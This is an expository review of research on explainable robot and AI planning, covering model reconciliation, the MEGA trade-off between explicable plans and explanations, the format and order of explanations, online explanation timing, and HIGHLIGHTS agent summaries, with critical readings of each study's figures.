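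The difficulty is that the expected route may be long, dangerous or blocked. The planner from the previous section, called MEGA, weighs words against extra cost by minimising

|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*)

Here |E| is the number of facts and the bracket is the plan's extra cost.

The averages from the experiment's maps show how the choice depends on α.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost of plan | Value to minimise |
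|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5α |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1 + 3α |
| Robot's optimal | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The explicable plan has the lowest value when 10.5α is less than 1 + 3α, so when α is below about 0.13. The compromise has the lowest value from there up to α = 0.5, where 1 + 3α reaches 2.5. Above 0.5, the robot should follow its own optimal plan and explain it in full.

On these figures, stating the first fact reduces the cost by 7.5, because it lets the robot switch from the explicable plan to the compromise. The remaining one and a half facts reduce it by only 3, or 2 per fact. A robot that can send a single short message should probably send it, even if it can't give a complete explanation of its best plan.

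However, the averages come from different problems, with 124 cases for the optimal plans, 25 for the compromises and 40 for the explicable plans. Few maps offered both a compromise and an explicable plan. The 2018 version of the study reports three such maps, and the 2019 companion paper analyses two. The average cost of the explicable plans may be high partly because they came from maps with long detours. The thresholds therefore illustrate how the formula works, but a designer would need the plan costs for the particular building to set α.

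### How MEGA chooses

Like the search for an MCE, MEGA starts with the person's model and adds corrections to it. For each corrected model, it finds the plan the person would then consider best and checks whether the robot could carry it out. It records the formula's value for each candidate and stops when it reaches a model in which the person's best plan is also the robot's best.

When α is zero, the robot chooses the plan that takes the fewest facts to explain. In the photograph example, it still had to explain one fact at this setting, because the expected route was blocked. Earlier methods for explicable planning could not supply that missing fact.

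When α is large enough, the robot always follows an optimal plan. Even then, MEGA can shorten the explanation, because it doesn't start from a fixed plan as the search for an MCE does. If two plans tie for the lowest cost, and one takes four facts to explain while the other takes two, MEGA can pick the second.

The search does not depend on α, so the planner can run it once and reuse the results. A rescue robot could compute its options before it enters the building, then raise or lower α as the radio link improves or fails. The explanation is also ready before anyone asks for it, so the listener doesn't have to wait for a search.

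Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the choice with a Mars rover watched by a Martian. The Martian has learned an old, very cautious version of the rover's rules and believes the rover must collect and report soil and rock samples before it takes a photograph. The rover can photograph a target from where it stands in one action, but the Martian expects a plan with six. The rover can either perform the unnecessary sampling or explain up to six differences to an impatient Martian. In the problems the researchers tested, the rover switched entirely to its own plan, with the shortest explanation, once α reached 1.

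They propose a more practical use, in robots that have just received a software update. The robot could introduce a few of its new abilities at a time and otherwise behave as it did before, so its users don't have to get used to every change at once.

Planning is slow when the models differ a lot. With ten differences, the rover problems took between 53 seconds and 18 minutes. Problems with a bartending robot took between 16 and 93 minutes. These times are for an approximate version that examines only one best plan in each corrected model, so it can miss some compromises.

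### What the listener gets from a compromise

A compromise plan takes fewer facts to explain than the robot's optimal plan, but participants asked for explanations of the two at similar rates. Before any explanation, both plans look suboptimal on the commander's map. Only the explicable plans reduced the number of requests.

MEGA's formula counts the facts in an explanation but not the interruption of having to ask. Suppose an interruption burdens the commander as much as f facts do, and she asks exactly when the plan looks suboptimal. The compromise then has a value of 1 + f + 3α and the optimal plan a value of 2.5 + f. The explicable plan is the best choice up to an α of (1 + f)/7.5, a limit that rises from 0.13 when f is 0 to 0.4 when f is 2. If f is more than 2.75, the compromise is never the best choice, and the robot should either do what the commander expects or follow its best plan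 and explain it fully. In practice the explicable plan would save less, since participants asked about a third of the explicable plans anyway.

The compromise can also make the commander overrate the plan. In the original three-corridor building, the compromise was to tell her only that corridor B is blocked and then clear the rubble there. This is the best plan on her corrected map, but the robot knows that corridor A is open and would cost 7 instead of 10. Whereas an incomplete PPE can make a commander reject the best plan, this short explanation makes her approve a worse one as the best. An explicable plan has the same effect without any explanation.

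This may be acceptable when communication is limited and she only needs a plan that works. It is harder to defend when she is comparing robots or deciding whether the job is worth the time. The omission could also confuse her later, when the robot or another teammate uses corridor A, which she still doesn't know about. The formula covers one plan at a time, so it doesn't count the benefit of facts that would make future plans easier to explain.

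The experiment could have shown how people judge explicable plans, but Chakraborti and colleagues chose not to report those judgements in detail. They define a correct answer for plans that came with an MPE, an MCE or a PPE, but don't specify whether participants should have called an explicable plan optimal, as it was on their map, or only workable, as it usually was in the building.

### Can a robot learn the right balance?

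*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), an early version of the companion paper, suggests learning α from each person instead of leaving it to the designer, and cites the two peaks as a reason. The robot could take its best route and explain it to people who like to ask for explanations, and stay closer to the expected route for people who don't.

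Request rates are a doubtful guide to α, though. Participants who asked often were willing to give up five points for a better chance of being right, but they never had to choose between a longer route and a longer message. Every explanation took the same number of points, so we can't tell from their requests how many facts they were prepared to read. Participants who rarely asked might have found explanations tedious, or might have trusted the robot and been happy with any route, and these two reasons call for different values of α. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to let people choose between route and message length, such as three more minutes of driving or two more facts.

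Chakraborti and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula mostly counts costs to the robot. A person has to interpret the explanation, and may find a plan harder to accept the further it departs from what she expected. They propose adding these burdens to the formula once repeated interactions provide a way to measure them.

A later framework, *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), makes explaining part of the plan. The planner can include messages among the robot's actions and account for what people learn from watching the robot. It still conforms to their expectations when it can. In the damaged building, the robot might turn its camera towards the rubble in corridor B before setting off through A. This takes a few seconds and no words, but it needs a link that can carry pictures. Over a weak radio channel, "B is blocked" would be easier to send.

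## Explanations of equal length: which facts and which format people prefer

A robot can show the commander the rubble on camera or radio "B is blocked." Both convey the same fact in different formats, so we can't choose between them by counting facts. The same is true of two different minimal explanations with the same number of facts. People seem to care which fact they get, but the evidence that format matters to them is weaker.

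### Facts about what actions do

Suppose planning software sends a parcel by lorry when its supervisor expected it to go by air. She thinks the plane is at the local airport, but it is elsewhere. She also thinks that unloading the plane would put the parcel at the customer's depot, but the parcel would end up at an airport an hour's drive away. If correcting either mistake alone would make the lorry look best to her, there are two minimally complete explanations (MCEs) of one fact each, one about the starting state and the other about the effect of an action.

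Model reconciliation algorithms treat these facts as equivalent. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) used a cargo-transport task to test whether people do too, and found that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions. On this evidence, the software should tell the supervisor where the plane unloads.

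A planner could follow this preference without making its explanations longer. It could count each effect as 1 and any other fact as 1.01, then choose the explanation with the lowest total. Among explanations of equal length, it would choose the one with the most effects, and it would never choose a longer explanation over one with fewer than 100 facts.

The finding needs more support before designers rely on it. Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, describes the study as preliminary, and it covered only one kind of task. The finding also doesn't help choose between every pair of equally long explanations. For example, Fetch's two MMEs both include the effect that tucking makes the robot crouch, and they differ only in which precondition they add.

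### Adding pictures to text

People may prefer one explanation but understand another better. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) tested understanding, comparing two formats and two kinds of fact. The study recruited 200 people online and gave them a faulty description of a delivery task with two cities, two trucks, two planes and one package. Half the participants were not told a precondition, that planes can fly only between hubs, and the other half were given the wrong starting location for the package.

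Participants first had to make a plan that worked under the faulty description. Thirty failed, and one more failed the attention checks, which left 169 people. They then received a correction, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plans.

The correction was in text for 83 participants. The other 86 used VizXP, a display that shows the delivery network as a map with moving vehicles. Beside the map, it lists the steps of the user's own plan and highlights missing or wrong preconditions.

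| Participants | Questions right out of 7, VizXP | Questions right out of 7, text | Repaired plan, VizXP | Repaired plan, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.40 | 4.76 | 70% | 63% |
| Corrected about the rule for planes | 5.09 | 4.48 | 67% | 63% |
| Corrected about the package's location | 5.72 | 5.02 | 72% | 63% |
| Computer science background | 5.40 | 4.34 | 79% | 59% |
| Other backgrounds (calculated from the rows above) | 5.40 | 5.17 | 65% | 67% |

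Across all participants, only the difference in questions answered correctly was statistically significant (p = 0.022). The test result is reported for 193 people, which doesn't match the 169 in the analysis. VizXP users who repaired their plans also took less time on average (203 seconds against 251), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

People with a computer science background scored the same as everyone else with VizXP but worse with text, so the gap between the two formats was wider for them. Kumar and colleagues conclude from this that the display is especially useful to experienced users. But there is no obvious reason why studying computer science would make a written correction harder to understand, and the two groups had only 29 and 41 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Among the other participants, VizXP made little difference to the scores and almost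 none in repairing plans.

The kind of fact mattered almost as much as the format. In both formats, participants answered about 0.6 more questions correctly when the correction was about the package's location than when it was about the rule for planes. Kumar and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of fact, and the questions may not have been equally hard. If the difference is real, it is still compatible with the preference for effects that Zahedi and colleagues found, because the rule about planes was a precondition.

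The VizXP screen also included the written explanation, so the comparison was not strictly between pictures and words. Kumar and colleagues also had VizXP users make their first plan with the display, so that nobody would have to learn a new display and a correction at the same time. Some of VizXP's advantage may therefore come from users understanding the delivery task better before the correction arrived.

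### The same advice in three formats

A later experiment, known as the Eggsbert study, kept the advice the same and varied only its presentation. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. The cooker had six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude, some of which were fixed for each egg.

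Software recommended starting values using Bayesian optimisation, a method that tries some settings, estimates how the result depends on them and uses the estimate to choose what to try next. The recommendations were slightly off, so participants had to improve on them in up to five attempts per egg.

All participants cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three different eggs with an explanation of which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. A third of the participants saw a bar chart, a third saw a list of rules with ranges of values, and a third read the same advice in sentences.

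With explanations, the share of perfect eggs rose from 29 to 54 per cent. Ratings of mental demand fell from 64.8 to 58.6 on a 100-point scale, although the overall workload score did not change significantly. Chakraborty and colleagues found no significant difference between the three formats in success, number of attempts, self-rated understanding, trust or workload.

These figures leave some doubt about the benefit of having an explanation, because participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first and had more practice by the second set. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit learning, but they had no group that cooked all six without explanations. The explanations also narrowed the range of possible right values, so participants may have found the task less demanding simply because it was easier.

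### Why the two results can both be right

VizXP users saw information that the text group didn't, including the state of the delivery network at each step of their own plan. The Eggsbert formats, by contrast, all gave roughly the same advice. Quite possibly, extra pictures help people but replacing a sentence with a chart does not.

The studies also measured understanding differently. Kumar and colleagues tested participants on the correction, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues asked participants how well they thought they understood. The studies measured task success more similarly, and neither found that format had a significant effect on it.

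The tasks may also affect which format people prefer. A map suits a problem about moving between places, but a few ranges of numbers are easy to read in almost any format.

The Eggsbert study could also have missed a small difference. With 71 people in each group, it could reliably detect a difference between two formats only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. VizXP's advantage on the comprehension questions was smaller, roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

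A robot with a weak radio link may lose little by sending a sentence instead of a picture if the message is a simple fact and the listener already knows the building.

### Reasons or remedies

The same fact can also be worded in different ways. The courier software could tell its dispatcher that the van isn't using the tunnel because it is too tall, or that a van under 2 metres tall could use the tunnel and save four minutes. The first explanation is causal. The second is counterfactual, which means it describes what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

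*From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared people's reactions to causal and counterfactual explanations in six smart-home scenes. Participants who said they liked short explanations that offer a solution tended to choose counterfactuals, and those who liked longer explanations that give reasons tended to choose causal ones. People strongly preferred counterfactuals when they felt a high need for an explanation and wanted to change what was happening. No explanation was generally the least popular option.

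If this applies to planning, a dispatcher who can send a smaller van would probably prefer the counterfactual, but a customer who only wants to know why the parcel is late can't act on that information.

### Choosing the fact that is easiest to believe

Equally short explanations can also differ in how plausible the listener finds them. Suppose the bridge is shut for repairs and also has a new weight limit that the van exceeds. Either fact alone rules out the bridge.

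Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, adapt a measure from the statistician I. J. Good that can rank such explanations. The first part is explanatory gain, which is how far an explanation ε raises the probability of a conclusion φ:

G(ε, φ) = log₂(P(φ | ε) / P(φ))

Explanatory power adds the probability of the explanation itself, before anyone gives it:

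EP(ε, φ) = G(ε, φ) + γ × P(ε)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much plausibility counts. The planner takes account of the listener by using her probabilities instead of its own.

Say the dispatcher thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the van can't use the bridge. She gives the repairs a probability of 30 per cent and the weight limit 10 per cent. Either fact would make her certain, so both have a gain of log₂(1 / 0.4), or 1.32. With γ at 0.5, their explanatory power is:

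- Repairs: 1.32 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.47
- Weight limit: 1.32 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.37

The software should therefore mention the repairs. Any positive γ gives the same order, because the gains are equal. The same would be true of tied MCEs if each made the listener certain that the plan was optimal. For such ties, the measure reduces to stating whatever the listener already finds most likely.

The value of γ matters when one of the explanations is only suggestive. Suppose the software could instead say that a road crew was at the bridge yesterday. The dispatcher thinks this is 45 per cent likely, and it would raise her belief that the bridge is unusable to 80 per cent. The weight limit scores higher when γ is 0.5 (1.37 to 1.23), but the road crew scores higher when γ is 1 (1.45 to 1.42), even though it leaves her unsure.

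Ranking every possible explanation takes too long on large problems. Vasileiou and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the planner takes the few most probable situations where the conclusion is true and looks for an explanation among the statements that hold in all of them. The explanation's probability is then at least the sum of those situations' probabilities. In one of their examples, the two most probable situations have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.20, and the method finds an explanation with a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the alternative.

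### When the explanation contradicts the listener

The measure works less well if the listener has to give up a belief. For this case, Vasileiou and colleagues add a second gain, which measures how much more probable the explanation becomes once she drops the belief. They also add to the plausibility term the probability she had assigned to that belief.

In the example, the listener gives the conclusion a probability of 0.5 and the explanation only 0.09. The explanation conflicts with a belief she holds with a probability of 0.90, and if she drops that belief, the explanation's probability rises to 0.5. The two gains are 1 and 2.47, and the explanatory power is 3.96 when γ is 0.5.

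Another explanation settles the same question, conflicts with nothing she believes and has a probability of 0.4. Its power is only 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2. The measure therefore ranks the explanation she will find hard to accept far above the one she already half believes. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to change her mind as much as possible, but not if it is to find the message she will accept most easily.

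It is also unclear whether people want the most probable explanation. According to Miller, they favour abnormal causes, which are often improbable. Vasileiou and colleagues evaluated their algorithms on benchmark problems, which can't show whether listeners would agree with the rankings.

A listener may also change more of her beliefs than the explanation requires. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three studies in which people given conflicting information consistently preferred to revise their beliefs in line with an explanation of the conflict, even when this seemed to change more than necessary. Two facts that support the same plan may therefore affect a dispatcher's next decision differently. If she hears about repairs, she might conclude that the bridge will be shut all month, whereas the weight limit would suggest that a lighter van could cross today.

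### Asking a language model what is plausible

To use explanatory power, a planner needs an estimate of how likely the listener thinks each fact is, and Vasileiou and colleagues leave open how it would get one. Language models might help, because their training text covers much of everyday life. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2023) tested a related ability. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 planning problems whose starting state needed changes and asked for the most reasonable ones. In one type of problem, furniture and walls blocked a robot vacuum cleaner. Removing a chair or table counted as reasonable, but removing a wall did not.

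In one version of the test, a search program listed sets of changes that would all work and the language model picked one, which is close to choosing between tied MCEs. When the changes had to make a particular plan possible, GPT-4 picked a reasonable set in 164 of the 258 problems for which the search found solutions (64 per cent). When they only had to make an unsolvable task solvable, it did so in 81 of 464 (17 per cent). These totals add up the results for the five types of problem, and differ from the paper's printed totals of 65 and 39 per cent.

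GPT-4 may not be the only reason for the lower figure, because the search stopped after a fixed amount of work and some lists may not have included a reasonable option. GPT-4 found reasonable solutions to more problems overall when it proposed the changes itself (264 of 563 problems of the first kind and 136 of 564 of the second). But some of its other proposals did not work at all, which could not happen when it chose from the list. Current models are much more capable, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

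A more lasting difficulty is that Caglar and colleagues asked which changes to the world would be reasonable, not which facts a person would readily believe. A chair is easier to remove than a wall, but "there is a wall in the way" is just as believable as "there is a chair in the way". A planner that used a language model to choose explanations would need to query the model about the listener's beliefs and give it only true corrections to choose from.

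## Giving an explanation in parts: order and timing

A listener receives even a short explanation one fact at a time. She may start changing her expectations after the first fact, and a bad order can make her change them twice. Progressive explanation methods search for the order that is easiest to follow. Online explanation methods give the facts while the plan is being carried out, each when the listener needs it.

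### The fact that came last

*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) illustrates the problem with a conversation between two friends. Amy suggests a trip to an outlet shop. Monica tells her that the car is ready and then that the rain will stop soon, and Amy becomes keener each time. Monica then says that it is a holiday and the shops are closed, so they should go to the park. All three statements are true, but the first two made Amy look forward to shopping when the shops were closed.

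If Monica mentions the holiday first, Amy is disappointed once and switches to the park. Hearing about the car and the weather then makes the park more attractive to her.

Zhang and Zakershahrak give shopping a cost of 5, or 1 if the car is ready and the sun is out. They give the park a cost of 10, or 9 under the same conditions. The table shows the best outing in Amy's model after each fact, assuming that the car alone doesn't lower either cost.

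| Order | Before | After one fact | After two | After three | Total change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, rain, holiday | Shopping, 5 | Shopping, 5 | Shopping, 1 | Park, 9 | 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Holiday, car, rain | Shopping, 5 | Park, 10 | Park, 10 | Park, 9 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 |

A progressive explanation is a complete explanation whose facts come in the order that minimises

ρ(M₀, M₁) + ρ(M₁, M₂) + … + ρ(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ)

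M₀ is the mental model before the explanation, and Mᵢ is the model after i facts. The function ρ estimates the effort of taking in one fact, which the table measures as the change in the cost of the best plan. Zhang and Zakershahrak also propose squaring each change, which penalises large changes more heavily and gives totals of 80 and 26 for the two orders. Another option is to count how many edits turn the listener's old plan into her new one.

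Monica does not have to start with the holiday. If she mentions the car, then the holiday, then the rain, the formula's total is still 6, because the car alone does not change Amy's plans. She should avoid the order that makes shopping look better and better before ruling it out.

If Monica has time for only one fact, she doesn't need to choose an order. The holiday alone is an MCE because it leaves the park as the only outing. Zhang and Zakershahrak also require Amy to expect the right cost, so they include the other two facts.

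### Finding the best order

Zhang and Zakershahrak tested their search on 20 cases from the Rover domain, without human participants. Fourteen cases needed more than one fact. In six of those, their search found an explanation with a lower total than an ordinary search for the shortest explanation did. In one of the six, it did so by adding a fact. Their search took about five times as long as the ordinary one on average.

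The search may also miss the best order. It is a type of search called A\*, which is guaranteed to find the best answer only if it never overestimates the remaining effort. In these tests, effort was the sum of the squared changes in cost, and the search estimated the remaining effort as half the square of the remaining gap in cost. If three changes of 1 remain, the estimate is 4.5, but the true total is 3. The published proof therefore holds only when one or two steps remain.

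A bigger uncertainty is whether changes in plan cost have much to do with mental effort. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) tried to learn the function ρ from the order in which people chose to give facts to someone else. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a scoring rule that would make it likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a scoring rule and looks for behaviour that scores well.

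The researchers assumed that the score for each step is a weighted sum:

ρ(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + … + θₖψₖ(M, M′)

Each ψ measures something about the step, such as how many actions differ between the listener's best plans before and after it, and each θ is a weight. In the algorithm, the probability of an order is proportional to e raised to its total score. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the orders people chose as probable as possible. It can then score orders for scenarios that nobody has explained yet.

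In the first experiment, a scavenger hunt, participants helped someone escape from an office building after an earthquake. Up to ten things could have changed, such as a fire blocking a door or a power cut, and participants reported the changes one at a time. The researchers recruited 122 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 93 responses. They trained the algorithm on 66 responses to five scenarios and tested it on 27 responses to three others. It predicted 23 of the 27 (85 per cent).

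The algorithm chooses one order per scenario, so the people it matched in each scenario all chose the same order. But they might have chosen it simply because it put the most alarming news first. Anyone would probably mention a fire before a computer passcode, regardless of how the fire affected the listener's plan.

### The escape room

The next experiment removed that difficulty by giving every fact the same form, such as "D is a danger zone". Someone had to cross a damaged nuclear plant, drawn as a maze, in which any of seven marked places could be dangerous. The algorithm learned its weights from 21 responses by people who had played the helper.

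New participants then played the person inside. They received the danger warnings in the learned order, in random order or in order of distance from the starting point, and had to find the best safe route. Afterwards they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which lower scores mean less demand.

| Order of warnings | People | Found the correct plan | Mental demand | Time pressure | Frustration | Overall workload |
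|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 27 | 26 (96%) | 56 | 55 | 26 | 42 |
| Random | 48 | 41 (85%) | 63 | 62 | 34 | 52 |
| Nearest first | 12 | 8 (67%) | 57 | 70 | 44 | 58 |

Zakershahrak and colleagues report that the difference in overall workload was statistically significant. They conclude that progressive explanations also improve performance, but the evidence for this is weaker. Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p value of about 0.25 for the learned order against the random order and about 0.02 against the nearest-first order, but only 12 people received the nearest-first order.

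The groups may not have been comparable either. The researchers recruited 163 people but used only 87 responses, leaving out anyone who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slowed people down, the time limit would have excluded those who struggled most with it. That could have hidden part of the learned order's advantage, and might also be why the groups were so uneven.

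The nearest-first result is still a useful warning, because listing dangers from near to far seems sensible and a designer might well choose it without testing it on anyone.

### Do people replan while they listen?

The formula assumes that listeners replan after each fact. If they replanned only at the end, the plans they would have made along the way would not matter. In 2020, Zakershahrak and colleagues concluded that people do replan during an explanation, at least for fairly complex tasks.

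Their evidence was the learned weights. In the escape room, two measures of how much the listener's plan changed had weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the change in the plan's cost had a weight of 0.04. The researchers attributed this low weight to the simple costs in the maze. Four measures of where each danger lay relative to those already mentioned had weights of 0.35 to 0.41, so position mattered almost as much as changes of plan.

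These weights came from the helpers who gave the warnings. They may reflect what helpers expected listeners to do, or just a habit of working tidily across the map. Nobody recorded what listeners were planning halfway through. The workload scores indirectly support the idea that listeners plan as they hear the warnings, since order should matter less to people who plan only at the end. But a muddled list is also harder to remember, which could explain the scores too.

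The paper defines ρ as an effort to minimise, but then uses it as a reward to maximise. Taken literally, the positive weights would favour the facts that most disrupt the listener's plan. The inconsistency is probably a slip in the notation, because the learned order produced smoother changes of plan in one test scenario.

In the 2021 version, Zakershahrak and colleagues no longer hypothesize that people replan during an explanation. They claim, more cautiously, that people interpret each new fact in the context of what they have already heard. Researchers could test for replanning directly by stopping listeners at unpredictable moments and asking which route they would take.

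### Explaining while the plan is under way

A progressive explanation still comes before the plan starts. Online explanation, first proposed in 2019, splits the explanation into parts and delivers them during execution. According to *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), the method can aim to explain the plan's opening steps, its optimality, or just the next action.

Fetch's operator, for example, expects the robot to pick up the block, so that step needs no explanation. Just before the robot tucks in its arm, it tells her that it has to do this to move. Timing explanations this way helps more in a long plan. If the courier's van had a second delivery in the afternoon, to a street that closes to traffic at three, the software could wait to mention the closure until the van was about to set off on that trip. In the morning it would tell the dispatcher only about the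 bridge and the tunnel. She would need both of those facts at once, because they justify the same turn onto the ring road.

To explain a plan in parts, a system has to predict which steps will puzzle the listener. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* proposes that the robot keep a list, for each action, of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action is not on the list, it explains the action before carrying it out and then adds it to the list. A household robot might explain once that it is opening the dishwasher before fetching the cups because it can't open the door with its hands full.

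The survey behind this rule also supports keeping such messages short. Its 33 participants rated explanations that gave only the key circumstances at 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.88 for those that listed many of the robot's beliefs and 1.59 for those that named only its goal. Under this rule, however, the robot will not explain a repeated action even when its reason has changed, because the list records which actions the user has seen but not the reasons for them.

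The main drawback of waiting to explain a step is that the listener cannot object to it until she learns the reason. Suppose the software has the bridge marked as closed, but the dispatcher knows it reopened an hour ago. She can correct the software if it gives its reasons before the van leaves, but if it waits until the van is turning onto the ring road, she has a few seconds to call the driver. A few seconds might not be enough to stop a robot that is about to knock down a wall.

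Model reconciliation does not account for this risk because it treats the system's model as correct. It would be safer to give each fact while the listener can still change the plan, even if the step it explains is some way off. Someone who has to approve the whole plan in advance needs all the reasons at the start, so online explanation would not suit her.

### Starting with the cause

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also vary the level of detail. Their hierarchical method groups related facts under a common cause. In their version of the damaged office, a power cut has locked one room with a PIN pad and disabled the lift. The robot first explains that the power is out, and gives details only if the person still doesn't understand its actions.

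The researchers compared this method with online and progressive explanation. Participants played the trapped person. After each message, they worked out the next action and wrote down what they thought the robot intended. They also marked any robot actions that seemed wrong. Three of the 36 actions were random ones the researchers had inserted, so an ideal participant would have marked three. The researchers recruited 68 people and used 54 responses.

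| Method | Accuracy | Actions questioned | Messages per scenario | Seconds to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 94.4% | 3.2 | 4.3 | 25 |
| Online | 86.6% | 4.7 | 9.3 | 43 |
| Progressive | 77.5% | 7.2 | 9.0 | 36 |

Online explanation did better than progressive explanation on accuracy and the number of actions questioned, although it used slightly more messages. This fits the idea that a reason is more useful when given with the step it explains than at the start, because the listener then has to remember it. The researchers expected online explanation to create more time pressure, because people have to take in facts while the plan is running. The hierarchical method had the lowest scores for mental demand and time pressure.

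The accuracy figures are less clear. In the paper's text, 94.4 per cent is the share of human responses that the algorithm matched (51 of 54), but in its table the same figure is labelled plan accuracy. The other two figures, 86.6 and 77.5 per cent, can't come from 54 responses each, because no whole number out of 54 gives either percentage. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, so we can't judge how reliable the differences are.

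The hierarchical method also sent fewer than half as many messages as the others, so some of its advantage may come from giving people less to read, as with the simplified Sokoban explanations. It also relies on the listener to work out what follows from the cause. A listener who is told "The power is out" will need the details as well, unless they know that the lift and the PIN pad need electricity.

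The experiment also cannot show whether people replan on their own as they listen, because participants had to give the next action after every message, which forced them to replan.

### What an interruption takes from the listener

A robot that explains online will interrupt people repeatedly. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of a related interruption, a question from the robot. Thirty students memorised ten words and walked to a workstation to write them down. A robot had to bring each student the right pen, and on the way it asked where they were going. Each student did one round without questions, then 15 with them.

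The questions hardly affected memory. Students recalled 75.3 per cent of the words in the round without questions, and averaged between 74.9 and 75.8 per cent across the conditions with questions. Only one of 27 comparisons on the memory task was significant, which is about what chance would produce.

Even so, students rated the robot as less helpful when it asked questions, whatever the timing, distance or wording. They found it significantly more distracting only when it spoke from five metres away or asked an open question ("What station are you going to?") rather than a yes-or-no question.

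The ratings are harder to interpret than the memory scores. The round without questions always came first, and the robot seems to have joined only afterwards, so it isn't clear what students had in mind when they rated their teammate in that round. Mannem and colleagues also note that the differences in ratings were often less than one point on a five-point scale.

An explanation may demand less of the listener than a question because it doesn't require an answer. But the online method needed nine messages per scenario in the damaged office, while each student heard one question per walk, which took about five seconds to ask and answer. A robot could reduce the burden by combining facts that the listener will need at about the same time, though it would then give some of them early.

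Good timing may also help people act without helping them remember. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) found in *Must AI Spell It Out?* that alerts chosen and timed to suit what listeners knew helped them detect problems as they arose, but did not make their beliefs more accurate overall afterwards. A dispatcher who hears each reason as the van reaches the relevant turn might therefore follow the whole trip but struggle to explain it to the next shift.

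### Sharing what the agent believes about its teammate

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), a larger study, gives some reason to doubt that extra information improves teamwork. Participants played an online game with a similar division of labour. The player walked to one of four stations, and a software agent, the fetcher, had to work out which one from the player's moves and bring the right tool. Players tried to finish in as few steps as possible.

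Some players could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible. Others could see this only by pressing a button, and the rest could not see it. The analysis covered 279 people, each of whom played four scenarios three times.

The information did not significantly affect the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928), workload (p = 0.235) or satisfaction (p = 0.11). Among players with the button, those who used it more often were neither more satisfied nor more successful.

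The paper's subtitle nevertheless states that sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". The claim rests on players' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. In the group without the information, 36 per cent expressed confusion about the fetcher. In the group that always saw it, 49 per cent described trying to influence the fetcher. Such comments suggest that players understood the fetcher better and felt more involved. But 45 per cent of those with the button still complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive, and scores on the satisfaction scale, for which everyone answered the same questions, did not show a clear benefit.

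Amitai and colleagues suggest that reading the display during play may have caused moments of overload that the questionnaire missed. The information may also have been less necessary than the warnings in the escape room. A player could learn much of what the fetcher believed by watching which way it moved, but nobody in the damaged plant could have known which passages were dangerous without being told.

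## What happens when time or message length is really capped

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had all the time and space they needed. Chakraborti and colleagues, for example, asked one group of students to explain routes briefly but let them mark as much as they liked. A real cap may force an explainer to leave out something the listener needs, and a deadline may leave the listener too little time to use the explanation.

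No experiment up to late 2026 seems to have varied the length of explanations under a deadline. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) comes close. Participants had either enough time or too little for a writing task, and could use a chatbot early, late, throughout or not at all, but the experiment did not vary how much the chatbot told them. Other studies limit either time or length, and few of them are about plans.

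### Judging an agent from five clips

Watching everything an agent does takes too long. A self-driving car might sit in traffic for an hour before it does anything informative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed summarising an agent's general behaviour in a fixed number of short clips from simulations. Their algorithm chooses the clips by scoring the importance of each situation s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

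Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual. The score is the gap in Q between its best and worst actions, so it is high when a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

Suppose a self-driving van meets four situations and the summary has room for two.

| Situation, in order | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit | Take it (90) | Miss it (60) | 30 |
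| Pedestrian steps out at night | Brake (75) | Drive on (−115) | 190 |
| Pedestrian steps out by day | Brake (80) | Drive on (−120) | 200 |
| Two similar streets | Go left (88) | Go right (87) | 1 |

The first two situations fill the summary. The daytime pedestrian then replaces the motorway exit, the lower-scoring of the two, and the choice of street scores too low to replace anything. The viewer sees the van react to pedestrians twice and learns nothing about how it drives on motorways. Amir and Amir therefore added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version that compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary. Here the daytime pedestrian would replace the night-time one, and the exit would stay.

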